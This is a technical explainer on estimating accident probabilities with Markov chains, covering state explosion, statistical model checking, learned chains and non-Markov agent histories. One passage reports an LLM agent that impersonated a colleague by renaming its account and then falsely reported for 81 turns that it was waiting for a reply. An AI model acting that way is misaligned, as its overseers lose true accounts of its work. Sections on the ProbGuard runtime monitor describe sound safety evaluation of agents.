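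These experiments probably favour random walks. Lu and Schuurmans note that the steep growth in solving time is a worst case that rarely occurs and often requires a dense matrix, and their random matrices were presumably dense. A discount factor (γ) of 0.8 also keeps the walks short. Their upper limit on the variance of an estimated entry is 1/(4(1 − γ)²), which is 6.25 at γ = 0.8 but 2,500 at γ = 0.99. If the variance were at this limit in both cases, achieving the same absolute error would take 400 times as many walks at γ = 0.99 as at γ = 0.8.

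### State explosion

Large chains usually arise because a system has many parts. If each of k components can be in m states, the whole system can be in mᵏ states, and verification researchers call this growth "state explosion". Ten copies of the four-state machine have 4¹⁰ joint states, or about a million, and 20 copies have about 1.1 trillion.

The joint chain is necessary only when the machines affect each other, for example when they share a repair crew and a fault in one machine delays the repair of another. Otherwise, the probability that at least one of ten machines has an accident is 1 − (910/911)¹⁰, or about 1 in 92.

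The communication network inside a computer chip is a more realistic example. Its routers pass packets of data to each other and store waiting packets in buffers. Waddoups and colleagues estimate that the number of states grows roughly as Sⁿ for n buffers with S states each. Their model of a network with 2 × 2 routers has 3.4 million states, and checking it exhaustively took ten minutes and 9.8 gigabytes of memory. A 3 × 3 network, which has 33 connected buffers instead of 12, was too large for a computer with 132 gigabytes of memory. If each buffer multiplied the number of states by the same factor as in the small network, the larger one would have about 10¹⁸ states.

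The way an engineer writes the model can cause part of the state explosion. In an early version of this model, the routers could act in any order within a clock cycle, which created many intermediate states that the real chip never enters. Waddoups and colleagues removed these states by making all routers update together.

### Building only the states that the policy reaches

A fixed policy may reach only a small part of the state space. Suppose a policy runs ten machines one after another and stops at the first accident. At any time, one machine is active and the others are waiting or finished, so the chain has 20 active states instead of about a million. A program can find the reachable states by starting from the initial state and repeatedly adding every state the policy can lead to from those already found.

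The saving disappears if the policy gives every action a nonzero probability, because it can then reach every state that any policy could reach. The program can still leave out states that are very unlikely. The true accident probability is then at least the probability computed on the remaining chain, and exceeds it by at most the probability of ever entering an omitted state.

### Merging equivalent states

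Two states are equivalent, or bisimilar, if they agree on every property relevant to the question and have the same probability of moving to each group of equivalent states. A program can merge equivalent states without changing the answer.

For ten identical machines, it is enough to know how many are working, degraded, finished and in an accident. This reduces about a million states to 286. For 20 machines, it reduces 1.1 trillion to 1,771. The program should build the smaller chain directly, because it could not store the larger one to merge its states.

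Merging requires exact symmetry. If every machine had a slightly different fault probability, it would matter which one was degraded, and the program could not merge these states. It also could not merge them if the question were about an accident in one particular machine. Matsumoto and colleagues write that equivalence is often too strict a condition for realistic chains.

### Path shortcutting

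Their 2026 method replaces sequences of moves with single moves. It preserves the answer to only one question, so it does not need equivalent states. On a model of a circuit built from unreliable components, it reduced the number of states from 18.8 million to 7.9 million and the total time from about 1,060 seconds to 494.

Removing states does not always speed up the calculation, because it can increase the number of transitions. In a model of computers electing a leader, the method removed 17 states but increased the number of transitions from about 5,300 to 132,000, which made the calculation take longer.

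Removing states contributed little to the 18-fold speed-up over Storm, which occurred on a contract-signing protocol where the method removed only 1,023 of 115,710 states. Matsumoto and colleagues found that their program was often faster than Storm even without path shortcutting, which they attribute partly to the simpler form in which the program passes the problem on. The circuit model is better evidence for the method, because their program took as long as Storm there without shortcutting.

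### Symbolic storage

A program can also store a chain in compressed form. The joint chain of ten machines running at the same time has about a billion nonzero transition probabilities, but each is a product of numbers from one small table. A decision diagram represents them as a branching series of questions about the state, such as whether the first machine is working, and stores any repeated part only once.

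This works well for regular systems, but the solution is usually less regular than the chain. If most states have different values, the program must store them individually. At 8 bytes per value, a billion states take 8 gigabytes and a trillion take 8 terabytes.

The best form of storage depends on the model. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) compares seven configurations of Storm on 96 benchmark cases, including ones that use ordinary sparse tables, decision diagrams, a mixture of the two, and merging. Even choosing the fastest configuration for each case gave correct results for only 87 of them.

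### Infinitely many states

In many systems, events happen after random waiting times rather than in regular steps. If a state includes the time left until each event, there are infinitely many states. In *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction*, D'Argenio, Hartmanns and Petri (2026) divide the possible waiting times into a finite number of intervals. Chance determines the interval, but the program considers both the most and the least favourable times within it. This produces an MDP with finitely many states, whose highest and lowest probabilities bound the true probability.

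Narrower intervals usually give tighter bounds but more states. In a model of a file server, increasing the number of intervals for the time between requests from 8 to 32 narrowed the bounds from 0.316–0.359 to 0.331–0.348 and raised the number of states from about 33,000 to 229,000. On larger versions of the server, the new program gave tighter bounds than an older tool using the same intervals, in about 30% of the time. When the times between requests followed an exponential distribution instead of a uniform one, the new program took more than six times as long as the older tool for similar accuracy.

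D'Argenio and colleagues say that model checkers can now solve MDPs with hundreds of millions of states on standard hardware. But even an MDP with many states can give bounds too wide to be useful. For one overloaded queue, their MDP had 2.2 million states and gave bounds of 0.000 and 0.979.

### Exact and statistical results for the same models

They also simulated each version of the file server 10 million times. The question was whether its queue would overflow within a certain number of requests. The last column of the table is calculated from the square-root law and gives the number of runs needed for a 95% interval as narrow as the exact bounds:

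| Queue length, requests | Exact bounds | States | Time | Simulation | Runs for equal width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5 | 0.331–0.348 | 229,000 | 2.3 s | 0.340 | about 12,000 |
| 5, 8 | 0.224–0.286 | 1.25 million | 17.4 s | 0.255 | about 760 |
| 5, 10 | 0.370–0.451 | 2.3 million | 38.0 s | 0.411 | about 570 |

The simulation results all lie within the exact method's bounds. Simulation is the better method for these three questions, unless 95% confidence is too low, because the probabilities are far from 0, only one starting state matters, and the exact method loses accuracy by using intervals. Simulation is also fast, since simulating a few requests 12,000 times should take well under a second. The exact bounds are meant to hold with certainty, but the program used the ordinary stopping rule for iteration, which does not guarantee that they do.

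Simulation could also handle much larger models of the chip networks. Waddoups and colleagues estimated the probability of voltage noise in an 8 × 8 network with less than 0.6 gigabytes of memory, because a simulator stores only the current state. Estimating one kind of noise took 21 minutes for this network and 56 minutes for the 2 × 2 network, so the time did not increase with the number of states. These results do not compare the two methods directly, because the exhaustive check answered different questions. For example, it established that no buffer in the 2 × 2 network ever overflows, and simulation cannot prove that something never happens.

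Kueffner and colleagues note that people usually apply statistical model checking to Markov chains that are known but too large to handle. Twenty different machines with a shared repair crew would be an example. Because the machines differ, their states can't be merged, and storing one value per state would take 8.8 terabytes. If the probability of at least one accident is about 1 in 46, as it would be for independent machines like the original, about 17,000 simulated runs estimate it to within 10%.

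Simulation may also be the better first step for a smaller system. Younes, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2004), in *Numerical vs. statistical probabilistic model checking*, compared both methods for checking whether a probability is above or below a given limit. They suggested using statistical methods as a first resort when designing a prototype, because a sequential test can stop as soon as the evidence is clear. Suppose the engineer wants to know whether a probability is below 0.45 or above 0.55, with at most a 1% chance of a wrong answer. If the true probability is 0.1, a standard sequential test needs about 29 runs on average, whereas estimating the probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence can take 9,701. The test takes much longer when the true probability is close to the limit.

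## Learning the chain from recorded runs

An engineer who has only a log of past runs can estimate the probability of an accident by counting the runs that ended in one, or by estimating the transition probabilities and solving the resulting chain. Sampling error in the transition probabilities leads to error in the solution. The solution can be much more accurate than the count, or no more accurate, depending on where the runs start and which states they share.

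### Counting transitions

The plug-in method estimates each transition probability as a fraction: the number of recorded moves from s to s′, divided by the number of recorded steps that start in s. The engineer puts these fractions and the average observed rewards into the Bellman equation and solves it. Suppose that a log of 1,000 runs of the four-state machine contains these steps:

| From | to working | to degraded | to finished | to accident |
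|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 8,900 | 100 | 999 | 0 |
| Degraded | 99 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The estimated probability of moving from "degraded" to "accident" is 1/110. Solving the learned chain gives an accident probability of exactly 1 in 1,000, which is also the fraction of runs that ended in an accident.

The plug-in and Monte Carlo estimates of the accident probability always agree when the log contains complete runs from a single starting state and there is no discount. In the log, the number of visits to a state equals the number of runs that started there plus the number of moves into it. The expected visits in the learned chain satisfy the same equations, so they match the log's visits per run. The log has 0.11 visits to "degraded" per run, and each leads to an accident with an estimated probability of 1/110, so the estimated accident probability per run is 1/1,000. The same argument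 applies to the mean run length. The plug-in method therefore needs exactly as many runs as Monte Carlo evaluation to estimate either quantity.

A chain of three stages, each with probability 0.1, shows why estimating each stage separately does not help. All N runs reach the first stage, about N/10 reach the second and about N/100 reach the third. The relative variances of the three estimated fractions are 9/N, 90/N and 900/N. They add up to 999/N, which equals the relative variance of estimating the overall failure probability of 0.001 by counting failures. Multilevel splitting does better because it starts new runs at each stage, so the later stages still have enough data.

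### Collecting data where they are scarce

For the machine, the relative variance of the estimated accident probability after N runs is 910/N. About 899/N of this comes from the estimated probabilities in "degraded" and 11/N from those in "working", because an average run spends only 0.11 steps in "degraded". Estimating the 0.01 probability of the accident step to within 10% at 95% confidence takes about 38,000 visits to "degraded", or nearly 350,000 ordinary runs.

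If the engineer can put the machine into "degraded" on purpose, 38,000 single steps are enough. If the engineer also knows nothing about the probabilities in "working", about 82,000 single steps from "working" and 78,000 from "degraded" give the overall accident probability to within 10%. That is a total of 160,000 steps instead of 3.5 million. The plug-in method can combine these steps even though none of them is a complete run.

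An evaluator can also learn the chain from logs that begin or end in the middle of a run, as long as the fragments were not selected for what happened in them. Keeping only the last minute before each accident, for example, would make accidents look far too common.

Estimates from such data are usually slightly biased, even though each fraction is correct on average. Lu and Schuurmans attribute the bias to multiplying estimates together. For example, if the probability of staying in a state is 0.9, the probability of staying twice is 0.81. An engineer who estimates the first probability from ten steps and squares it will get 0.819 on average. With more data, this bias shrinks faster than the random error.

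Sometimes the engineer cannot restart the system or choose its state, and has only one long recording. In *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains*, Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019) show that the length of recording needed to learn the whole chain necessarily depends on the chain's spectral gap, which measures how quickly the effect of the starting state fades, and on how often the chain visits its rarest state. The engineer can learn about that state only when the system is in it.

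### Runs that meet in a shared state

The plug-in method gains accuracy when runs from different starting states pass through the same state. Suppose 100 starting states have ten runs each, all the runs enter one shared state, and 30% of runs from there end in failure. Counting failures separately for each starting state gives a standard error of 0.145. The plug-in method uses all 1,000 runs to estimate the probability of failure from the shared state, which reduces the standard error to 0.0145.

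In *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, Cheikhi and Russo (2023) explain the effect with the example of a website that tests 100 versions of a page. Some visitors click through to a checkout page, which is the same for all versions, and some of those complete the purchase. The direct method counts the sales for each version. The plug-in method multiplies each version's click rate by the purchase rate of everyone who reached the checkout.

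Suppose each version has 1,000 visitors, 10% of them click, and 10% of those who click buy. The direct estimate of a version's sales rate has a relative standard error of about 31%, compared with about 10% for the plug-in estimate. Nearly all of the plug-in estimate's error comes from the click rate, because each version's click rate has to be estimated from its own visitors alone.

Cheikhi and Russo derived a general formula for this gain. For a starting state s and a later state s′, let C(s, s′) be the fraction of all visits to s′ that come after a visit to s. The average of these fractions over the later states, including s itself, is the inverse trajectory pooling coefficient C(s). The weight of s′ in this average is proportional to

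(expected visits to s′ from s) × (variance that the next step from s′ adds to the return).

As the number of runs grows, the ratio of the plug-in method's mean squared error to that of Monte Carlo evaluation approaches C(s). In the website example, the version's own page has a fraction of 1 and a weight of 1/11, while the checkout has a fraction of 1/100 and a weight of 10/11. The weighted average C(s) is 0.1, so Monte Carlo evaluation would need ten times as many visitors for the same accuracy. If all runs start in s, every fraction is 1 and the plug-in method is no more accurate than Monte Carlo evaluation, as in the machine example.

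They also tested the formula on random chains arranged in layers of five states, with each step leading to the next layer. With 2,000 runs of 120 steps, the mean squared error of a starting state's value was about five times smaller with the plug-in method. This is roughly the expected gain if a fifth of the runs start in each of the five states and soon mix. In another test, runs of 20 steps from different starting states stayed apart until a chosen step. The gain was smaller the later they met, and when they met only at the end, both methods gave identical estimates.

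Sharing is justified only if what visitors do after reaching the shared state doesn't depend on how they got there. If visitors who saw a misleading page are less likely to buy at the checkout, the pooled purchase rate is too high for them. The engineer could make "checkout after version 7" a separate state, but the versions would then lose the benefit of sharing data.

### Differences between states

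The gain can be much larger when the engineer is estimating the difference between two values, for example to decide which of two actions is safer. In the layered chains, the plug-in method's mean squared error for such a difference was up to 100 times smaller than Monte Carlo evaluation's. The Monte Carlo error grew in proportion to the length of the runs, while the plug-in error stayed constant.

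Both estimates use the same number for everything that happens after the runs meet, so any error in that number cancels out of the difference. Cheikhi and Russo prove that the plug-in error depends on the crossing time instead of the full length of the runs. The crossing time is the expected number of steps until two runs, one starting from each state, have both visited some state, though not necessarily at the same time, when their random events are matched to make that expected number as small as possible.

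The machine also shows this effect. A fault raises its accident probability by 10/911, or about 0.011. This increase depends almost entirely on what happens before the machine leaves "degraded", because a recovered machine is in the same position as one that had no fault. About 38,000 single steps from "degraded" are enough to estimate the increase to within 10%, even if the engineer knows very little about "working". Monte Carlo evaluation with equal numbers of complete runs from the two states would need about 83,000 runs, or 880,000 steps, for the same accuracy.

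### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference (TD) learning can share data in the same way without storing a table of transitions. According to *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2018), Sutton proposed it in 1988, and it is one of the most widely used algorithms in reinforcement learning. It keeps one estimate V(s) for each state and changes it after every step from s to s′ with reward r:

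V(s) ← V(s) + α × (r + γV(s′) − V(s)).

The expression in brackets is the difference between two successive predictions, and the step size α is the fraction of that difference added to the earlier estimate. For example, suppose the current estimates of the accident probability are 0.001 for "working" and 0.012 for "degraded". When the machine moves from "working" to "degraded", a step size of 0.1 raises the first estimate to 0.0021. Monte Carlo evaluation would update the estimate only after the run ended, based solely on whether it ended in an accident.

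If the engineer repeats these updates on the same log with suitably decreasing step sizes, the estimates converge to the solution of the learned chain. Cheikhi and Russo's results therefore apply to this version of TD learning as well as to the plug-in method. After a single pass through the data, the estimates also depend on the initial guesses and the step sizes.

Singh and Dayan (1998) calculated this dependence exactly in *Analytical Mean Squared Error Curves for Temporal Difference Learning*. For a known chain with rewards only at the end, their program calculates the mean squared error after each run without simulating learning. They examined a family of TD methods with a parameter λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0, each update uses only the next state's estimate, as in the formula above. Higher values pass corrections further back along the run, and λ = 1 is equivalent to Monte Carlo evaluation.

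On a random walk with 19 states, the exact curves matched the average of more than three million simulations to four decimal places. On a walk with only five states, the simulated average was still wrong after 15 million simulations. With the chosen step size, a few simulations produced very large errors, the largest above 200,000, so these learning curves were hard to estimate by simulation for the same reason that rare accidents are.

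The calculations also show why TD learning can be better than Monte Carlo evaluation in one experiment and worse in another. The best λ changed with the number of runs, and higher values worked better when the initial guesses were poor. Larger step sizes usually sped up learning but left a larger final error. An earlier version of the work, *Analytical Mean Squared Error Curves in Temporal Difference Learning*, found that on one chain with many repeated visits, λ made little difference after the first few runs if the step sizes were well chosen. But choosing the best step sizes required complete knowledge of the chain, and Singh and Dayan warn against generalising from their examples.

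### How small errors grow

A small error in a transition probability can greatly change the calculated return if a run passes through the same state many times. A process that gives a reward of 1 per step and continues with probability 0.99 has a mean return of 100. If the engineer estimates that probability as 0.995, the calculated return is 200.

For a discounted value, suppose that the rewards are known and that the engineer has observed n steps from every state. For large n, the variance of the plug-in estimate is approximately

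(γ²/n) × Σ D(s, s′)² × Var(s′), with D = (I − γP)⁻¹.

Here D(s, s′) is the discounted number of visits to s′ in a run from s, and Var(s′) is the variance of the value of the state that follows s′. Errors therefore matter most in states that runs visit often and from which the next step can greatly change the expected return.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error is at most about 1/(1 − γ)^1.5 divided by √n. For a fixed absolute error, the required n therefore grows at worst with the cube of 1/(1 − γ). A value and the discounted number of visits can each be as large as 1/(1 − γ), and multiplying them gives a looser bound, proportional to 1/(1 − γ)². The tighter bound uses the total variance of the return, which limits how much the next step can matter over a whole run.

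A simple process reaches this rate. It earns 1 per step until it breaks down for good, which happens with probability 1 − γ at each step. If the engineer estimates the breakdown probability from n observed steps, the standard error of the value is about 7.5/√n at γ = 0.9 and 249/√n at γ = 0.99. The same absolute accuracy therefore takes about 1,100 times as many steps at γ = 0.99. The value is also about ten times larger there, so the same relative accuracy takes only about 12 times as many.

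Many chains need a smaller n than the worst case. If the values of the possible next states never differ by more than a fixed amount, however close γ is to 1, the required n grows at most with the square of 1/(1 − γ). Measured in simulated steps, averaging returns has the same worst-case rate as the plug-in method, because the variance of a return can grow with the square of 1/(1 − γ) and the useful length of a run grows with 1/(1 − γ).

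Bounds that depend on the particular chain are therefore more informative than a single worst-case rate. Pananjady and Wainwright (2020) and Khamaru and colleagues (2020) derived such instance-dependent bounds. Cheikhi and Russo point out that this work identifies problems that need little data, but does not explain when sharing data is the reason they need so little.

### Transitions missing from the log

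A transition that never occurs in the log gets an estimated probability of 0. A log of 1,000 runs of the machine has about 110 visits to "degraded", but a third of such logs contain no accident. A chain learned from one of those logs would have an accident probability of exactly 0, and solving the chain more precisely would not change this estimate.

Laplace smoothing avoids these zeros by adding a small number, often 1, to the count of every possible transition. With three possible moves from "degraded" and no accident in 110 visits, the estimate becomes 1/113. This happens to be close to the true probability of 0.01. If the true probability were one in a million, the smoothed estimate would be almost 9,000 times too high. The engineer also has to know which transitions are possible, and cannot learn this from a log alone.

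### Guarantees for a learned chain

In 2020, Bazille and colleagues derived guarantees for two uses of a learned chain. If the engineer wants only the probability of failure from the starting state, plain fractions are enough. As in the machine's log, the learned chain gives the same answer as counting failures, so learning it takes no more runs than statistical model checking. For an absolute error of ε = 0.1 with 95% confidence, 185 complete runs are always enough.

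A uniform guarantee is harder to obtain because it covers the probability of reaching any set of states from any starting state, even if the engineer chooses them after collecting the data. This guarantee uses smoothing because the learned chain must contain every possible transition. The guarantee must also account for how errors accumulate.

Let η be a limit on the total error in the transition probabilities of any one state. In ℓ steps, the errors can change the answer by at most ℓη. Suppose that from every undecided state there is a probability of at least c that the question is settled within those ℓ steps, either because the run has reached the target or because it no longer can. Only the remaining runs, a fraction of at most 1 − c, can accumulate further error. Adding up the blocks of ℓ steps gives a total error of at most

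ℓη × (1 + (1 − c) + (1 − c)² + …) = ℓη/c.

For the machine's accident probability, blocks of two steps have c ≈ 0.10, so the bound is about 20η. In the earlier slow system, which stays in its only active state with probability 0.999999, the bound is 1,000,000η. From that state, the system moves to an accident with probability 0.0000005 and to safety with the same probability. Estimating these probabilities as 0.00000025 and 0.00000075 would change the estimated accident probability from 0.5 to 0.25.

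The conditioning number B is the largest value of ℓ/c over all the questions that the guarantee covers. To limit the final error to ε, the engineer needs transition probabilities with an error of roughly ε/B. By the square-root law, this multiplies the required number of observations by B². The full condition is that the number of visits to every state must be at least

(1.1B)² × H,

where H is the number of observations needed to estimate a single probability to within ε. The factor 1.1 allows for the error that smoothing adds. At ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, H is at least 46, and it increases slowly with the number of states.

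In their tests on small systems without rare states, the uniform guarantee needed four to seven times as many observations as an estimate of a single failure probability. It needed far more for a system in which nine components could be broken at once. A failure probability can be known to be small even if the state with nine broken components never appears in the log, but the uniform guarantee also covers what happens after the system enters that state.

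No method can extend the guarantee to every question about the order and number of events in a run. Suppose the true probability of a fault is 0.01 per step and the learned probability is 0.011. The probability that more than 1.05% of the first ten million steps have a fault is then practically 0, but the learned chain gives practically 1. More data would reduce the error in the learned probability, but a similar question about a longer run could still get a badly wrong answer.

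### ProbGuard

The program ProbGuard uses a learned chain to monitor AI agents while they work. In *PROBGUARD*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested it on a simulated self-driving car and a simulated household robot controlled by a language model. An expert chooses yes-or-no questions that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. In one example, the stove was off and the robot was in the kitchen at the start of 184 recorded steps. The robot turned the stove on in 31 of them, which gives a transition probability of about 0.17.

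ProbGuard solves the learned chain for the probability of staying safe from the current state. If this probability falls below a threshold, it stops the agent or adds a warning to the agent's prompt. One solution covers every state, so the program can store the probabilities and look them up. For the household robot, this reduced the time per decision from about 430 milliseconds to less than 50.

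The household results show how much the intervention matters:

| Intervention | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting prevented most of the unsafe behaviour, but the robot then completed only about one task in ten. The warnings seem more useful because they reduced unsafe behaviour by about two thirds and preserved four fifths of the completed tasks.

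In driving, ProbGuard gave a warning before the violation in all seven dangerous scenarios. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms in safe drives. The longest of the seven scenario averages for warning time was 15.84 seconds, but three were below one second, including one of 0.01 seconds. With a threshold of 0.7, the longest average rose to 38.66 seconds, but the alarm also went off in every safe drive, which made it useless.

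Wang and colleagues learned each chain from only 30 runs, far fewer than the guarantees require. For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, they report these numbers:

| Guarantee | Conditioning number | Runs required |
|---|---|---|
| One reachability probability, driving | not needed | 185 to 1,016 |
| Uniform, household tasks | 1 to 481 | 530 to 10⁵ |
| Uniform, driving | 10⁷ to 10⁸ | impractical |

The difference between the two settings comes from how often the state changes. A household task moves from one stage to the next, but the car's state stays the same in more than 99.9% of steps. Some moves between states have probabilities below 10⁻⁵. With a conditioning number of 10⁷, the formula requires more than 10¹⁵ visits to every state. Wang and colleagues therefore used plain fractions for driving and gave up the uniform guarantee.

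The upper figure for household tasks looks too low. With a conditioning number of 481, the formula requires about 13 million visits to every state, so 10⁵ runs would be enough only if each run visited every state more than a hundred times on average.

The smaller guarantee for driving also covers less than a monitor needs. Bazille and colleagues proved it only for the probability of failure from the starting state, while ProbGuard uses the probabilities from whatever state the car is in, including states that appear only a few times in the log.

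With 30 runs, the Okamoto–Hoeffding bound guarantees even the probability from the starting state only to within about 0.25, which is more than the 0.2 between neighbouring thresholds (0.3, 0.5 and 0.7). Wang and colleagues say they wanted to find out whether the monitor gives useful warnings with little data, not to certify the learned chains. A monitor can give useful warnings without accurate probabilities if its probability of staying safe is lower in dangerous situations than in safe ones. An evaluator who wants to state an accident probability also needs the probabilities to be accurate.

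More runs reduce the sampling error, but Wang and colleagues warn that none of these guarantees covers a poor choice of states. If the yes-or-no facts leave out something about the past that affects the risk, the learned probabilities can be misleading even with many runs.

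## When the chosen states are not Markov

Exact analysis assumes that the current state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next. This assumption can fail because the engineer merged states that behave differently, or because the policy's actions depend on earlier events, as a language model agent's do. The equations then still have a solution, but it may describe a different system. Averaging complete runs does not require this assumption, because each run that ends in an accident is counted as one, whatever led to it.

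### Merging two states of the machine

Suppose the log of the four-state machine records only whether it is running, finished or in an accident, so "working" and "degraded" become one state, "running". The machine runs for 9,200/911 steps on average and has an accident in one run in 911. The learned chain therefore moves from "running" to "accident" with probability 1/9,200 and to "finished" with probability 910/9,200.

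The merged process is not Markov, but solving this chain still gives the right averages, an accident probability of 1 in 911 and a mean length of 10.1 steps, as it would for any log of complete runs from one starting state. The chain can give wrong answers to other questions, and answering those is the main reason for building one. After a fault, the true accident probability is about 1 in 83, but a monitor using the merged chain would still report 1 in 911. The merged chain also puts the chance of an accident in the first two steps at about 1 in 4,800, but the true chance is 1 in 10,000 because a fault has to come first.

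### When merging is harmless

A chain is lumpable for a grouping of its states if the groups form a Markov chain. Kemeny and Snell proved that this holds for every starting state exactly when all states in a group have the same total probability of moving into each of the other groups. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) repeats their example of the weather in the Land of Oz. The probability of sun is 1/4 after either rain or snow, so rain and snow can be merged into one state, "bad weather". Sun and rain can't be merged, because the probability of snow is 1/2 after sun but 1/4 after rain.

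The machine's "working" and "degraded" states fail this condition, since only "working" can lead to "finished". Most groupings in practice fail it too. *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability* (2012) notes that lumpable chains are "nowhere dense" among all chains, so an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities can destroy lumpability. *Inference of higher order substitution dynamics by Markov chain lumping* (2008) remarks that real data never meet the condition exactly. When the condition fails, the merged process is generally a hidden Markov model, in which the probabilities depend on a state the observer cannot see.

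Groups of states that are only approximately Markov may still be accurate enough. Suppose that no state's probability of moving into any set of groups differs from the merged chain's by more than η. These differences add up over a run like the sampling errors in a learned chain, so the calculated accident probability is wrong by at most η times the mean number of steps. This bound can be useful for a common event, but guaranteeing the machine's accident probability to within 10% would require an η of about 0.00001.

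### Policies with a memory

A language model agent chooses each action after reading the transcript so far. What happens next in its environment may also depend on earlier events. Wang, Wei and colleagues, in their work on ProbGuard, give the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The state "stove on, robot elsewhere" is the same after one minute as after nine, but the danger is greater after nine. Adding the number of minutes the robot has been away to the state solves this problem but turns one state into ten or more.

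Remembering the last k steps takes up to mᵏ states if each step has one of m labels. With ten labels and three steps, there are 1,000 states and 10,000 transition probabilities. A log of 1,000 ten-step runs would contain only about ten visits to each state on average.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) estimated how many past actions help predict an agent's next action. For SWE-agent, which uses a language model to fix software bugs, the uncertainty was 2.16 bits without context, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. It fell to 1.06 bits given the last action, 0.80 given the last two and 0.79 given the last three, so two actions seem to be enough for this purpose and one is not quite enough. The estimates are rough, though. On a set of website tasks, adding the second action raised the uncertainty from 0.74 to 0.79 bits, although extra context should not make the next action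 harder to predict.

These averages also give little information about the few steps that determine whether a run fails. In 347 tasks performed by one agent, *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) found that planning, exploring and then planning again was the only three-step pattern with a statistically significant link to failure. A chain whose state is only the latest action must assign the same risk of failure after this pattern as after any other sequence ending in planning.

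The relevant event can be much earlier in the run. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs. The median fault appeared 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between a fault and its visible consequence was 67% of the run. They also describe an agent that was supposed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for information. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. In a chain with a "waiting for a reply" state, this agent would have the same transition probabilities as one whose message had reached the right person.

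Some programs search for suitable states automatically. *ATLAS* (2026) uses an algorithm that separates histories when the behaviour observed after them differs. This is close to checking lumpability from data, but two histories that differ only in the risk of a rare accident will usually look alike in the data.

Another approach is to limit the agent's memory. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026), the agent keeps no raw history and acts on a short summary that it updates at every step. The summary can then serve as part of the state. However, it is meant to preserve the agent's performance, so it may not predict accidents. The environment may also respond to things the summary omits. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot user, whose next message depends on the whole conversation.

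### Two kinds of run that look the same

A Markov chain's predictions can be badly wrong outside the data, as a small example shows. Half of all runs never fail, and the other half fail with probability 0.2 at each step. An engineer records 100 runs of up to ten steps. Nothing in the log distinguishes the two kinds of run, so the engineer uses a single active state, "running".

The 50 safe runs contribute 500 steps. The 50 fragile runs contribute about 223 steps and 45 failures. The estimated hazard, the probability of failure per step for a run that has not yet failed, is therefore 45/723, or about 0.062. Solving the fitted chain gives these results:

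| Failed by step | True probability | Fitted chain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30% | 22% |
| 10 | 45% | 47% |
| 50 | 50% | 96% |

The chain's prediction is nearly right for step 10 but almost twice the true value for step 50. About 90% of the runs that survive ten steps are safe ones, but the chain still applies a hazard of 6.2% to all of them. The true average hazard of the surviving runs falls from 10% at the first step to 2.4% at the tenth, even though no individual run becomes safer.

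Adding the kind of run to the state would make the process Markov, but the log does not record it. Adding the step number instead lets the chain reproduce the failure curve up to step 10. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) takes this approach for episodes of up to 20 steps, with a hazard that can differ at every step. It also reports Kaplan–Meier curves, which estimate the fraction of runs still going after each step without assuming a shape for the curve. Neither method gives a hazard beyond step 20.

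Monte Carlo evaluation has the same limit. The ten-step runs give a correct estimate of 45% at step 10 but no estimate for step 50. The engineer has to simulate 50 steps to get one.

### TraceToChain

An engineer can at least test whether a learned chain's states are adequate. In April 2026, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* introduced TraceToChain, a program for doing this. It describes each step of an agent's run by features such as the tool used or the error code received. It then groups similar steps, treats each group as a state, and estimates the transition probabilities by counting, with Laplace smoothing. It can use the resulting chain to calculate the probability of success within any number of steps.

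In the first test, TraceToChain checks for memory by comparing the chain with a second-order chain, in which the next state depends on the last two states. The second-order chain has more adjustable probabilities, so it nearly always fits the data better. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) corrects for this. It selects the second-order chain only if the logarithm of the data's probability increases by more than the number of additional parameters, which is about 120 with five active states.

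The second test is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that uses only successful runs. It measures the largest difference between the cumulative distributions of predicted and observed times of success. TraceToChain accepts the chain only if it passes both tests.

Combining the test of success times with the memory test works better than testing success times alone. On 15 artificial data sets from a second-order chain, the test of success times rejected none and the memory test rejected all 15. On 30 data sets from a first-order chain, both tests correctly accepted every one.

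*Measuring the Unmeasurable* then tested the whole procedure on seven sets of 400 runs, fitting a chain to half of each set and comparing its predictions with the other half. Each set's largest difference between the predicted and observed probability of success, at any horizon up to 50 steps, was at most 0.053, with a median of 0.048 across the sets. With only 200 test runs per set, sampling error alone could cause differences of this size, so the result is about as good as the test could have shown, but a real error of a few percentage points could have gone undetected.

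The seven sets are named after real agent frameworks, such as ReAct and AutoGPT, but a program generated their runs from absorbing chains and added noise to the features. The results show that TraceToChain can recover a Markov chain when there is one, but they don't show whether real agents behave like one. TraceToChain was not tested on raw runs from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, or τ-bench, which simulates conversations with customers. According to the paper, such a test would first require consistent definitions of each step's features.

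### What such tests can miss

Neither test would find the problem in the example with safe and fragile runs. While a run continues, its last two states are both "running", so the second-order chain makes the same predictions as the first-order chain, and the AIC is better for the simpler first-order chain. No run reaches success within ten steps, so there are no success times to compare. A test of failure times would do better, because 66% of the observed failures occur in the first four steps, whereas the fitted chain predicts 48%.

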